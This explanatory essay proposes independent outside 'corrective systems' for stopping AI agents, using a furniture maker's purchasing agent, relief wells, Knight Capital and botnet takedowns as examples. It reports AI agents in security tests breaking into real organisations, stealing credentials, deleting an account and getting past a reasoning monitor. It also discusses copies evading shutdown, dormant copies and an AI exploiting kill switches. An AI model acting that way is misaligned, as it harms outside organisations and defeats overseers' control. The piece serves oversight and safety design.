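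Chip licences would stop a deployment unless somebody kept approving it, whereas all the existing routes require somebody to act against it. Requests for new licences would probably pass through the chips' owner, but an owner who refused to cooperate would get none, and the chips would stop.

Responders with a separate switch also need separate information. Feldgoise and colleagues list what responders need to work out before ordering a shutdown, including where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive measure that would end it, who controls that measure, and how to check that it has worked. The operator is often the best source for the first and last, but in the Brown case its logs are false. A relief-well crew can measure the target well's position itself. Cloud providers' records are the nearest equivalent for AI, but each provider can see only the machines it rents out.

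## How would an independent corrective system for AI be built?

The bank, the cloud provider and the model's developer can each stop part of the furniture maker's purchasing agent, but nobody has prepared them to act together. A corrective system would give them a joint, rehearsed response that works without the operator's help. This design is a proposal adapted from relief-well practice, and only the parts with a named source come from published work.

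Suppose an outside firm, the responder, runs the corrective system. Before launch, the furniture maker signs contracts that let the other companies act on the responder's order during an incident without asking for further consent. The responder has its own staff and rents computers from a different cloud provider.

### Before launch: a list, a route and a test

Just as relief-well planners work from records of the target well, the responder would work from an inventory of every model instance that serves the agent, every credential the agent can use, and every host (a machine that runs the agent's software). Each entry would name the company that can disable that item. Financial rules already require something similar. Under *Article 12 Kill functionality*, which derives from an EU directive, an investment firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately and to identify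 the trading algorithm, trader or client responsible for each one.

If only the furniture maker kept the inventory, it could be out of date, or as false as the logs in the Brown University example. The responder would therefore collect the same information from the other companies, such as the bank's list of cards it has issued and the cloud provider's list of machines it rents out. If an item appears on their lists but not on the furniture maker's, somebody has to explain it before launch. This check can't reveal an account at a company the responder has never heard of. To limit that risk, the cloud provider could let the agent's machines connect only to services in the inventory, so the agent couldn't use an account elsewhere from those machines.

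The responder then needs a route to each item and has to test every route on the finished deployment. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons not to trust an untested route. It applies hazard-analysis methods from other safety-critical industries to AI coding agents inside a developer's own company, and lists 35 types of scenario in which control fails. In several of them, somebody gives the right order but it fails because a saved login still works after permissions change, the order reaches the wrong instance, the software has moved to another machine, or programs that it started keep running. The scenarios were generated with a language model, so the list shows what could go wrong but not how often.

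For the purchasing agent, the tests might look like this:

| What has to stop | Outside route | Test | Fault the test might reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | The developer disables the company's access key | The agent asks the model to compare two prices | A second key still works |
| Payments | The bank freezes the agent's account | The agent tries to pay one euro | The agent can still pay from another account |
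| Email | The email provider suspends the address | The agent writes to a supplier | That morning's login stays valid for hours |
| The agent's software | The cloud provider cuts its machines off from the network | An outside computer tries to reach them | The software moved to a new machine last week |

If any test fails, the agent doesn't start work. This rule adapts IOGP's advice to reconsider a well that no relief well could kill. Safety engineers would call it a safety constraint, a limit that a system must stay within. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) treats any operation outside such limits as a loss of control, a far broader use of the term than Gruetzemacher's.

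One of Carlucci and colleagues' constraints forbids any dependency that would prevent an emergency shutdown. If such a dependency arises anyway, the AI must take no further safety-relevant action until someone restores the ability to shut it down. So if the furniture maker changes banks, the agent stops buying until the responder has tested a freeze at the new bank. Drilling has no close parallel to a deployment that can change its bank, software or host from one month to the next.

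A failed test should normally lead to a change in the deployment. Suppose the agent pays from the company's main account. The bank could freeze that account, but the staff would go without wages, so the responder would hesitate to give the order. A separate account for timber removes the problem. Someone has to keep topping it up, but a separate account is much easier to arrange before launch than during an incident.

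### How fast must the stop be?

Relief wells can take months to drill, so they are a poor model for how quickly an AI corrective system must act. Carlucci and colleagues require overseers to detect and stop any safety-relevant action faster than the AI can carry it out. When overseers can't keep up, the AI has to slow down, or something has to hold back its output until they catch up.

The largest loss before a stop takes effect is roughly the value of each order times the number of orders per minute times the response time in minutes. If the agent can spend 5,000 euros on an order, places one every two minutes and runs for half an hour before anyone stops it, it can spend 75,000 euros. Half an hour is realistic because, according to Carlucci and colleagues, human review takes about that long to begin at the AI developers whose published material gives a time.

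If the furniture maker could bear a loss of only 20,000 euros, the bank could limit the agent to four full-size orders every half-hour. Or it could hold each payment for an hour, so that the responder could cancel it before any money left. The company would then occasionally miss a bargain from a supplier who wanted to be paid at once. Holding payments also wouldn't recall emails the agent had already sent, so messages need their own limit.

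### During an incident

Suppose the bank notices a dozen large payments to timber merchants the company has never used and alerts the responder. The responder would then take four steps.

1. Confirm the target. The responder compares the bank's records with the inventory and telephones two of the merchants, combining several signs as Thad Allen did at Macondo. The furniture maker may run another agent that pays wages, and stopping that one by mistake would leave the timber orders running. While the evidence is unclear, the bank extends its hold on payments, which is easy to undo.
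2. Cut credentials and computing. The bank freezes the account first, because money is the immediate harm. The developer then disables the model key, the email provider suspends the address and the cloud provider isolates the machines, leaving them switched on for investigators. The responder gives these orders from its own accounts and telephone lines, which neither the agent nor the furniture maker can use.
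3. Verify. Each company reports what it can see from its side. A refused payment is a warning as well as a success, because if the frozen account receives another request an hour later, something is still running. The responder shouldn't trust the first quiet spell, given how the fire in Blount's log came back.
4. Keep it stopped. The blocks stay in place until the responder has found the cause, removed it and tested every route again.

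Carlucci and colleagues list revoking credentials, isolating the network and terminating machines as alternatives for when normal shutdown has failed. An outside responder would use these first, because the operator controls the normal shutdown. Carlucci and colleagues also warn that a sudden stop can leave a task half done. The agent might have cancelled the old order for glue but not placed the new one, so the responder would have to give the company a list of unfinished tasks.

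The last step depends on Gruetzemacher's distinction between containment and threat neutralisation. Containment stops an AI system from operating freely by cutting off the infrastructure it needs, but the system may survive in a confined or dormant state. Neutralisation removes the threat. If responders lift containment before neutralisation, a surviving system could operate freely again.

The same distinction separates capping a well from killing it. The capping stack at Macondo stopped the oil, but until the static kill, the reservoir was still pushing against the valves, and reopening them would have restarted the spill. Freezing the purchasing agent's account is like capping the well. If the agent ordered timber because of a forged price list and still relies on that list, it will order the same timber again as soon as the bank lifts the freeze.

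The responder would neutralise the fault by having the company delete the forged list. When an AI has exceeded its permissions, Carlucci and colleagues' constraints add further work, including revoking credentials derived from the originals, removing accounts the AI created and restoring settings it changed. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until somebody has verified that the threat is gone. The purchasing agent could spend its first week back drafting orders for a person to approve.

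The comparison with wells is weaker at this stage. Engineers can test a cement plug with pressure, and the reservoir behind it doesn't respond to the test, but an AI system that works against its overseers may behave well while they check it. Gruetzemacher considers neutralisation far harder in such cases, and notes that the surest method is to leave some containment in place indefinitely. For the furniture maker, that would mean going back to human buyers.

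### Knight Capital and the power to cut off a trader

Stock trading is the nearest working precedent, because fast automated systems have already run out of control there. On 1 August 2012, software at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders into the market in about 45 minutes. The orders produced 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second, and the firm eventually lost over $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

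The cause was a missed update. A technician had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old function, which the firm had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders happened to switch it on. The old function should have stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 the firm had moved the counter it relied on and had not retested the function.

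Knight Capital had warnings, but no system halted trading in response to them. From about 8 a.m. its systems sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, and the staff didn't act on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then watched the unwanted shares pile up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring tool didn't display the limit, raised no automatic alarm and couldn't block orders.

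While the system was still trading, the staff looked for the fault and made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This switched on the old function there as well. In the responder's terms, the staff tried to neutralise the fault before containing it, and they had the wrong target. The SEC found that the firm needed clear guidance for its technical staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

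A trading venue, such as a stock exchange, can disconnect a member firm from outside. *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions*, published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, requires venues to be able to suspend a member's access on their own initiative and to have a kill function that cancels the member's unfilled orders. The venue receives every order the member sends it, so it doesn't depend on the member's monitoring.

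*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires trading venues to prepare in advance. A venue must assess its own compliance before it deploys a trading system and at least once a year afterwards. Its conditions for members must cover the use of the kill function, so that firms know about it before they trade. Where a venue has to monitor trading in real time, it must issue alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. Its compliance staff must either be able to use the kill function themselves or always be able to reach the people who can.

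Some exchanges also have a procedure for restarting trading after a stop. The Federal Register (2019) describes a Nasdaq kill switch that cancels a member's orders and blocks new ones until someone enables re-entry. The member triggers this switch itself, so it isn't an independent control, but it makes restarting a separate step from stopping.

These rules show that companies will accept an outside off-switch as a condition of access to something they need. At Knight Capital's average rate in 2012, a cut-off after one minute would have let through about 90,000 trades, or 2% of the total. But the firm was sending orders to several venues, and each can block only its own market. A kill function also doesn't reverse completed trades, just as freezing an account doesn't reverse completed payments. And a misbehaving AI might look for another way into the market, which a faulty trading program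 doesn't do.

### Would both systems fail together?

A corrective system is only useful if it works when the operator's own controls have failed. Suppose that each fails once in 100 uses. If the failures are fully independent, both fail together once in 10,000 uses. Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures come from a common cause, such as a login service that both of them use. The common cause strikes once in 1,000 uses, and each system fails separately nine times in 1,000:

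0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.001081

Both systems now fail together about once in 925 uses, almost eleven times as often as before. Over 90% of these joint failures come from the common cause, so making either system more reliable in other ways would hardly help.

The responder can look for physical common causes by switching off the furniture maker's login service, internet connection and cloud account in turn, and checking that every route still works. Shared mistakes are harder to find, because people who build separate systems can misunderstand the same thing. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 programs.

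Twenty-seven students at two US universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. The researchers ran the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a version they trusted. Six programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded in more than 99% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

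About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, some students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, but forgot that 180 degrees counts as well as zero. Supporters of the technique criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson had tested only one problem, with short programs, and said the result did not mean that separate versions were useless.

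A repeat with AI supports both parts of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents and tested the 48 programs that passed a first check. The agents used models from several developers and wrote in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected by chance. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake.

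Letting three programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times. Voting removed the errors of the occasional bad program, and most of the remaining failures came from the mistake the programs shared.

Shared errors would affect a responder that used a language model to judge whether an order looked genuine. A forged invoice that deceived the agent might deceive the responder's model too. An obvious precaution is to choose a model from a different developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps by having 15 models judge the same true and false claims. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

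P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

One of the two main measurements read the models' internal activity. In that measurement, the average correlation was 0.36 between two models from the same family and 0.26 between two from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. In the other measurement, it was slightly higher for those pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so an accurate second model is a better choice than one that merely comes from another company.

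Correlation matters more when each system rarely fails. The table applies the formula to systems that each fail once in 100 uses. The correlations come from much more error-prone models, so the figures are only a guide to scale.

| How the failures are related | Both fail about once in |
|---|---|
| Fully independent | 10,000 uses |
| A tenth of failures shared | 925 uses |
| Correlation of 0.26 | 374 uses |
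| Correlation of 0.36 | 273 uses |
| Every failure shared | 100 uses |

Other measurements show that extra models can add little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

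Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Shared failure also depends on the subject. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all the models failed on the same 5.2% of questions in a mathematics test, but at least one model correctly answered each of the 130 questions in a graduate-level science test. The same paper explains that correlations between pairs of models can't show how often a whole group will fail together. The responder would have to measure that directly, using examples like the orders it expects to see.

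The results support using checks of a different kind, such as a fixed spending limit at the bank and a telephone call to the supplier. A forged invoice can't change the bank's limit, even if it deceives the model. Disagreement between checks can also trigger a stop. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that ran two programs side by side and turned the signals red when their results differed. Likewise, the bank would hold the payment if the model approved an order that the supplier knew nothing about.

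Testing alone can't prove that two systems are independent. To be 95% confident that they fail together less than once in 10,000 uses, the responder would need about 30,000 trials with no joint failures. At one drill a day, that would take 82 years. Simulations are much faster, but they contain only the faults that someone thought to include. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* reached the same conclusion about software that must almost never fail, and found the arguments for assuming independence too weak. The responder should therefore plan for a joint failure rate closer to once in 925 uses than once in 10,000.

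### A way in for attackers

A route that lets the responder stop the agent could let a criminal stop it too. Someone who broke into the responder's systems could freeze the furniture maker's purchases and demand money to release them. If the responder served thousands of companies, one break-in could stop the agents at all of them. In 2025, Nvidia similarly argued against building kill switches into AI chips because hackers and other hostile parties could exploit them.

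The argument is strongest for chips, because a flaw in a chip's circuits is hard to repair after sale and every chip of the same design shares it. The argument is weaker against the purchasing agent's routes, because most of them exist whether or not anyone builds a corrective system. The new danger is that an impostor could give orders to the bank or the cloud provider.

Keeping the responder's powers narrow can reduce that danger. The responder can have services cut off, but it can't read the company's email, make payments or give the agent instructions, so a thief who took over the responder's systems could disrupt the company's business but not empty its account. The bank could also call the responder back on a known number before acting, and require two people there to confirm the order. Petrie's chip design also requires several independent parties to approve the use of its keys. These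 checks take time, and the agent keeps running while they happen unless the bank is already holding its payments.

Old routes also need to be removed. Knight Capital's losses began with a function that had gone unused for nine years but had never been deleted. The responder should cancel its access when the furniture maker retires the agent, and treat any route it has stopped testing as a fault.

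An attacker might instead disable the corrective system so that a misbehaving agent could keep going. Gruetzemacher proposes that a compromised circuit breaker should disconnect the AI by default. But that makes it easier to sabotage the agent, since damaging the breaker would stop it. Whether disconnecting by default is worthwhile depends on what happens when the agent stops. A train can wait safely at a red signal, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Knight and Leveson note that the Airbus A310's wing-flap control system could be allowed to disconnect after a disagreement only because the crew had backup procedures for landing without it.

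The furniture maker can manage for a few days without new timber, so disconnecting its agent is a sensible default. A hospital whose agent orders medicines would first need staff who could take over the ordering the same day.

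## What changes when the target can copy itself and act in many places?

The furniture maker's purchasing agent is an easy target because, like a blown-out well, it stays in a known place. The responder has a list of the machines, accounts and keys it uses, and the agent doesn't go beyond them. A more capable AI system might move, resist or run as several copies.

"Many places" can mean two things. An agent may run in one place and act in many, as the purchasing agent would if a single server sent orders to forty timber merchants. Switching off the server stops new orders, but the forty merchants still have the old ones. Or a model may itself run in many places at once. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. A single company can still withdraw each model from all its sites. Stopping a model becomes hard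 when copies run on machines that belong to unconnected people, some of whom don't know about the copies or won't help.

| Where the system runs | What one successful stop achieves | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| On one server | Ends all new actions | Effects the agent has already caused elsewhere |
| On many servers under one company's control | Ends all new actions, if the company cooperates | The same effects |
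| On many servers with unconnected owners | Ends one copy's actions | The same effects, and every other copy |

### One source, many effects

Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 belong in the first row. They happened during security tests built by an outside firm, Irregular, in which a Claude model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's computers. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations. In each run, a single instance worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

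Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed the incidents at the time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began checking its old test records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and the next day it found three incidents among 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not detected anything either. The search had missed a batch of records, and a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August, when staff were collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

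| Model | How the run ended | What it had already done elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The session ran out of time | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a company's database |
| Internal research model | The model recognised a real company and stopped | Copied files and left a remote-control program on an outside system |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the target stopped responding | Copied users' data and deleted an account |
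| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model used up its allowance of text | Collected passwords and changed an outside system's settings |

In the Mythos 5 case, an outsider acted quickly. PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes, automatically removed the harmful package after about an hour. By then 15 systems had installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages to check them. One of these systems leaked its login details, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. Neither removing the package nor ending the session could cancel those login details.

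A relief well doesn't clean up spilled oil either, but the oil can't start another blowout. A stolen password or a program left on someone else's machine can start another intrusion, so after stopping the source, responders would have to visit every place it had touched. They would need records of where it had been. Anthropic had complete transcripts because it was running a test, but the furniture maker might have much less.

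The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught a separate incident while its tests were still running. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems and contained the incident within about an hour. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to Out-Law News, the institute ended the tests, quarantined the affected environments and, later that day, had access to the models disabled for all users. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the activity began on 25 July, and the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

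So the agents had up to three days before anyone noticed, and about an hour afterwards. The delay at Anthropic was at least twelve weeks for the April runs and about half a year for the January one. Without faster detection, a faster off-switch would have made little difference in any of these cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automatic check the company has since added to its tests. It screens for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is the right place for the control, because an action that never runs has no effects to undo.

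### A target that can move

Software can leave a machine much faster than a drilling crew can reach a well. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection of 10 gigabits a second would copy them in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. The copy would also need enough suitable chips to run on, and getting those is harder than transferring the weights.

An agent that sends its questions to a developer's service can move even more easily, since its software may be only a few megabytes. But wherever it goes, it has to send requests to the same service with a working key, and the developer can refuse them. Moving therefore helps an agent escape from its operator or cloud provider, but much less from the company that serves the model. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and found no case among them in which Claude had copied itself out.

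An AI system still has to run somewhere. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, electricity, factories and autonomous robots as infrastructure that an advanced system would need to function worldwide. A model that leaves one computer has to move to another, and every computer has an owner and a power supply. But the model's location isn't fixed, so information about where it was an hour ago may be useless.

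### Copies nobody can recall

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. The developer can't take them back. Deleting the original file doesn't affect copies that people have already saved, and disabling an access key won't stop those copies because they run without the developer's service.

Barnett and colleagues warn that once the weights of a powerful model are available to the public or to malicious actors, it becomes very difficult to prevent their use. The measures they consider ready apply before release. A developer can give selected users controlled access, or a government can restrict the publication of high-risk models. They also list models that would run only on particular hardware, so that a leaked copy would be useless elsewhere, but they give this measure their lowest readiness rating.

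Publishing weights has advantages too. A hospital that keeps its own copy doesn't lose its model when a developer closes its account or goes out of business, but a criminal who keeps a copy doesn't lose it either.

A saved copy does nothing until somebody runs it, and most people who run an open-weight model do no harm with it. A corrective system would therefore have to find one harmful deployment among thousands of harmless ones and act on that deployment's machines, accounts and connections, rather than target the model itself.

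### Ninety-nine per cent is not enough

At Montara, the relief well crew missed repeatedly but eventually succeeded because there was only one target and it stayed in place. If an AI has many copies, missing one may undo the work of stopping the others.

Suppose there are 100 copies, and responders have a 99% chance of reaching each one, independently of the others. The chance of reaching all of them is

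0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So in nearly two-thirds of such operations, at least one copy would survive. On average the responders would miss exactly one.

| Number of copies | Chance of reaching all, at 99% each | Chance of reaching all, at 99.99% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% |

A copy that escaped the first sweep because it was on a computer nobody had thought of would probably escape a second for the same reason. A second sweep would raise each copy's chance of being found from 99% to 99.99% only if it found 99% of the survivors, which would require them to be as easy to find as the other copies were.

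Shared faults make a backup less reliable, but they can help responders who have to reach *every* copy. In the extreme case, where all 100 copies are found together or missed together, responders reach all of them 99% of the time but none of them the other 1%.

The danger from a surviving copy depends on whether it can restart the activity. One leftover instance of the purchasing agent is a nuisance if its payment account is frozen, but a copy that can find new accounts and machines could rebuild the whole population. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices. These would be harder to find than active ones because they send nothing and use almost no power.

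### Stopping copies faster than they spread

Time is often on a relief-well crew's side. A population of copies, however, could grow while responders were at work.

Let *N* be the number of copies. Each hour, responders stop a fraction *f* of them, and then the survivors increase by a fraction *g*. After one hour the number is

N × (1 − f) × (1 + g)

The population shrinks only if (1 − f)(1 + g) is less than 1, which means

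f > g / (1 + g)

If the survivors grow by 50% an hour, *f* must exceed 0.5 ÷ 1.5, so responders have to stop more than a third of all copies every hour. If the survivors double each hour, the threshold is half. These growth rates are invented for illustration. Small differences in *f* near the threshold have large effects, as the next table shows for 100 initial copies whose survivors grow by 50% an hour.

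| Share stopped each hour | Copies after 6 hours | Copies after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 134 | 323 |
| One third | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | 53 | 8 |
| 50% | 18 | Fewer than 1 |

Assuming that a response team can stop a fixed share of the copies each hour is generous. It is more likely to have a fixed capacity, say 40 copies an hour. If the remaining copies grew by half each hour, a team that started with 100 copies would face 90 the next hour, then 75, then about 53, and would finish in the fifth hour. If it started one hour later, it would face 150 copies, then 165, and would fall further behind every hour. The break-even point is 120 copies. The one-hour delay would make the team fail, whereas a six-week delay at Aliso Canyon prolonged the leak but did not prevent a relief well from reaching the leaking well.

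Responders can also try to reduce *g*. A copy needs a machine to run on, and renting one takes money and an account. Barnett and colleagues suggest stricter identity checks, or proof that a customer is human, at cloud providers, online financial services and websites where people hire freelancers. If such checks cut hourly growth from 50% to 10%, responders would need to stop only about 9% of copies an hour instead of a third. The checks could be in place long before any incident. They would do little against copies running on hijacked computers, because someone else has already paid for those machines.

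### No steel to find

Ranging can rely on the steel in the target well, however poor the survey records are. An AI model has no equally dependable signal.

Barnett and colleagues mention tracing a system through its IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. This can lead to a data centre, or only to a relay, a machine that passes on traffic from elsewhere. They add that tools for recognising AI-written text might also help to locate a system. In their optimistic scenario, the system has spread only to a few data centres that are easy to find. In their pessimistic one, many copies are running on personal computers or a network of hijacked machines, and tracing them could be "effectively impossible".

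The closest equivalent to a well's steel is probably the AI chip. Chips are physical objects, made by relatively few companies and each shipped to an address. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to tracking shipments or inspecting data centres. They give a middle rating to gathering AI chips into a few registered sites, and their lowest to chips that report their own location. A complete register would show responders where the chips were, but not which ones were running the harmful deployment. Relief-well crews have a similar problem when many wells sit close together under a platform, but they can compare their measurements with the target well's surveyed path.

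Investigators might do better by working backwards from the harm. A payment leads to an account, and a login leaves a record on the system that accepted it. In one of the Opus 4.7 runs, the model found user accounts on the real company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left there. The company hadn't noticed them.

An agent's own account of its actions is less reliable evidence. Anthropic tested monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning after a run has finished. The monitor would have caught the other test incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated and nobody was being harmed. When Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the results of each action in isolation, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said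 that the results were signs of a real system for about 1% of its actions.

### A target that looks for another way

Oil can react to a cap by escaping through broken casing, but it goes only where pressure and rock allow. Engineers can calculate those paths beforehand, as they did at Macondo. An agent that meets an obstacle can search for a way around it, and its next step is much harder to predict.

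Gruetzemacher builds his framework on the difference between accidental and adversarial loss of control. An accidental loss of control, such as automated systems driving one another into a spiral, ends when someone breaks the connection between them, so preset circuit breakers suit it. In an adversarial case, the system adapts to each countermeasure, so responders need a planned series of increasingly severe steps. Gruetzemacher cites reports of models resisting shutdown in experiments as one reason to plan for the adversarial case.

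But an agent can get around a stop without wanting to survive. In the incident with the internal research model, the test environment automatically switched off the target computer after 24 hours. While looking for that computer, the model reached the open internet, scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets and broke into systems unrelated to the exercise. As far as the record shows, it was only trying to finish its task. Likewise, if a bank freezes the purchasing agent's account, the agent might look for another way to pay.

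Anthropic replayed parts of this run with changes. When it gave the model unmistakable evidence that the internet was real, the model left the real systems alone, but it always began to search for other targets that might be simulated. When the instructions included a command for giving up on a broken task without penalty, the model used it every time within four steps of discovering that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its impossible task, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times during the run. A working exit would take an operator almost no effort to provide, and it might prevent some incidents that would otherwise need a corrective system.

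An exit helps only if the agent is willing to take it. The replays also suggest that verbal limits weaken within a few steps. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when it was reminded what it was allowed to touch immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. Responders also shouldn't count on an agent deciding to stop by itself. The internal research model did so when it recognised a real company, but in replays from that point it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

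A target that can react also complicates testing before launch. The responder's drills block the purchasing agent's payments, email and model access one after another, so an agent that keeps records of its work might learn every way it can be stopped. Drills for a relief well don't carry this risk. The responder could run the drills on a duplicate of the deployment and then erase the duplicate, or clear the agent's records afterwards, though either precaution makes the test slightly less realistic.

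### Botnets, the closest precedent

Police forces have experience stopping botnets. A botnet is a large network of computers that someone has infected with malicious software and controls remotely without the owners' knowledge.

Emotet was one of the largest botnets. Criminals used it to break into computers and then sold the access to other criminals. German police had been investigating it since August 2018. In January 2021 authorities from eight countries, coordinated by Europol and Eurojust, took over its infrastructure, several hundred servers around the world. The US Department of Justice put the number of computers infected over the previous nine and a half months at about 1.6 million. The police didn't have to find each one, because infected machines regularly contacted Emotet's servers for updates. The police replaced the update with their own file, which cut the machines off from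 the criminals. On 25 April a timed command removed Emotet from the computers that had received the file.

The result was impressive, but in November 2021, less than ten months after the takeover, security researchers saw Emotet spreading again with help from another botnet called TrickBot. The police file also didn't remove other malicious software that Emotet had already installed, so a machine free of Emotet could still be under someone's control.

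A more recent operation targeted a version of PlugX, malware that the US government attributes to hackers backed by China. French police and the security company Sekoia had found that a command built into the malware could make infected computers delete it. The FBI tested the command and obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024. By the time the last one expired on 3 January 2025, the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. This version spread through USB sticks, and the command could clean a stick only while it was plugged in, so a forgotten stick could infect a cleaned computer again.

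Both operations show that responders can reach thousands or even millions of copies without the owners' help, but they did so through a channel that the malware kept open. An AI model running on its own copy of the weights doesn't need to contact a central server and may offer no such channel. An agent that relies on a developer's service has to contact that service, which makes it an easier target than Emotet in that respect.

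AI copies have another weakness that botnets lack, because a leading AI model needs expensive chips and a lot of electricity, which limits where it can run. Emotet used so little computing power that it could hide on an ordinary office computer. Smaller AI models run on laptops, though, so this weakness shrinks as they improve. Emotet also needed people to rebuild it, which took several months, while a capable AI system might rebuild itself much faster.

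### Options with global reach

If copies had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe, responders might consider measures that don't require finding each one. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three such measures that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. It leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

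The first is counter-AI software, in two versions. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue system needed. "Hunter/killer AI" would track the system down and remove it. The hunter's makers could give it an advantage by running it on whole data centres while the rogue system scavenged for machines. But it would need enough independence to beat an adaptable opponent, which would make it harder to control. If the vermin had a built-in off-switch, the rogue AI might discover it and use it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative.

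The second option is to shut down the internet, which would slow the system's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate. Vermeer considers three ways of doing it.

- **Routing.** The largest network companies could withdraw the announcements that tell other networks how to reach them. Nearly the whole internet would become unreachable, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and all or nearly all of them would have to act together.
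- **Names.** Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run the 13 root servers on which the internet's address book depends. Without those servers, most lookups would probably fail after about a day. People need names like these much more than software does, and an AI system could use numerical addresses directly.
- **Cables and exchanges.** There are more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would keep working.

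None of these would remove any copies of the system. People would still have to hunt them down without the internet, while payments, public safety services and industrial controls were failing.

The third option is to set off a nuclear explosion high above the ground, producing an electromagnetic pulse that could induce damaging voltages in electronics over a wide area. Vermeer estimates that the field from one explosion would exceed 75% of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. A metal-sided building without windows would weaken the field tenfold, and data centres may be similarly well shielded. The pulse could also wreck the electricity grid, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for an attack and retaliate.

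Vermeer notes that if responders know which buildings to hit, they would have better methods than an electromagnetic pulse, such as cutting the power. A pulse would therefore be worth considering only against a system too scattered to target, and using it that way would require the most warheads and do the most damage to everyone else.

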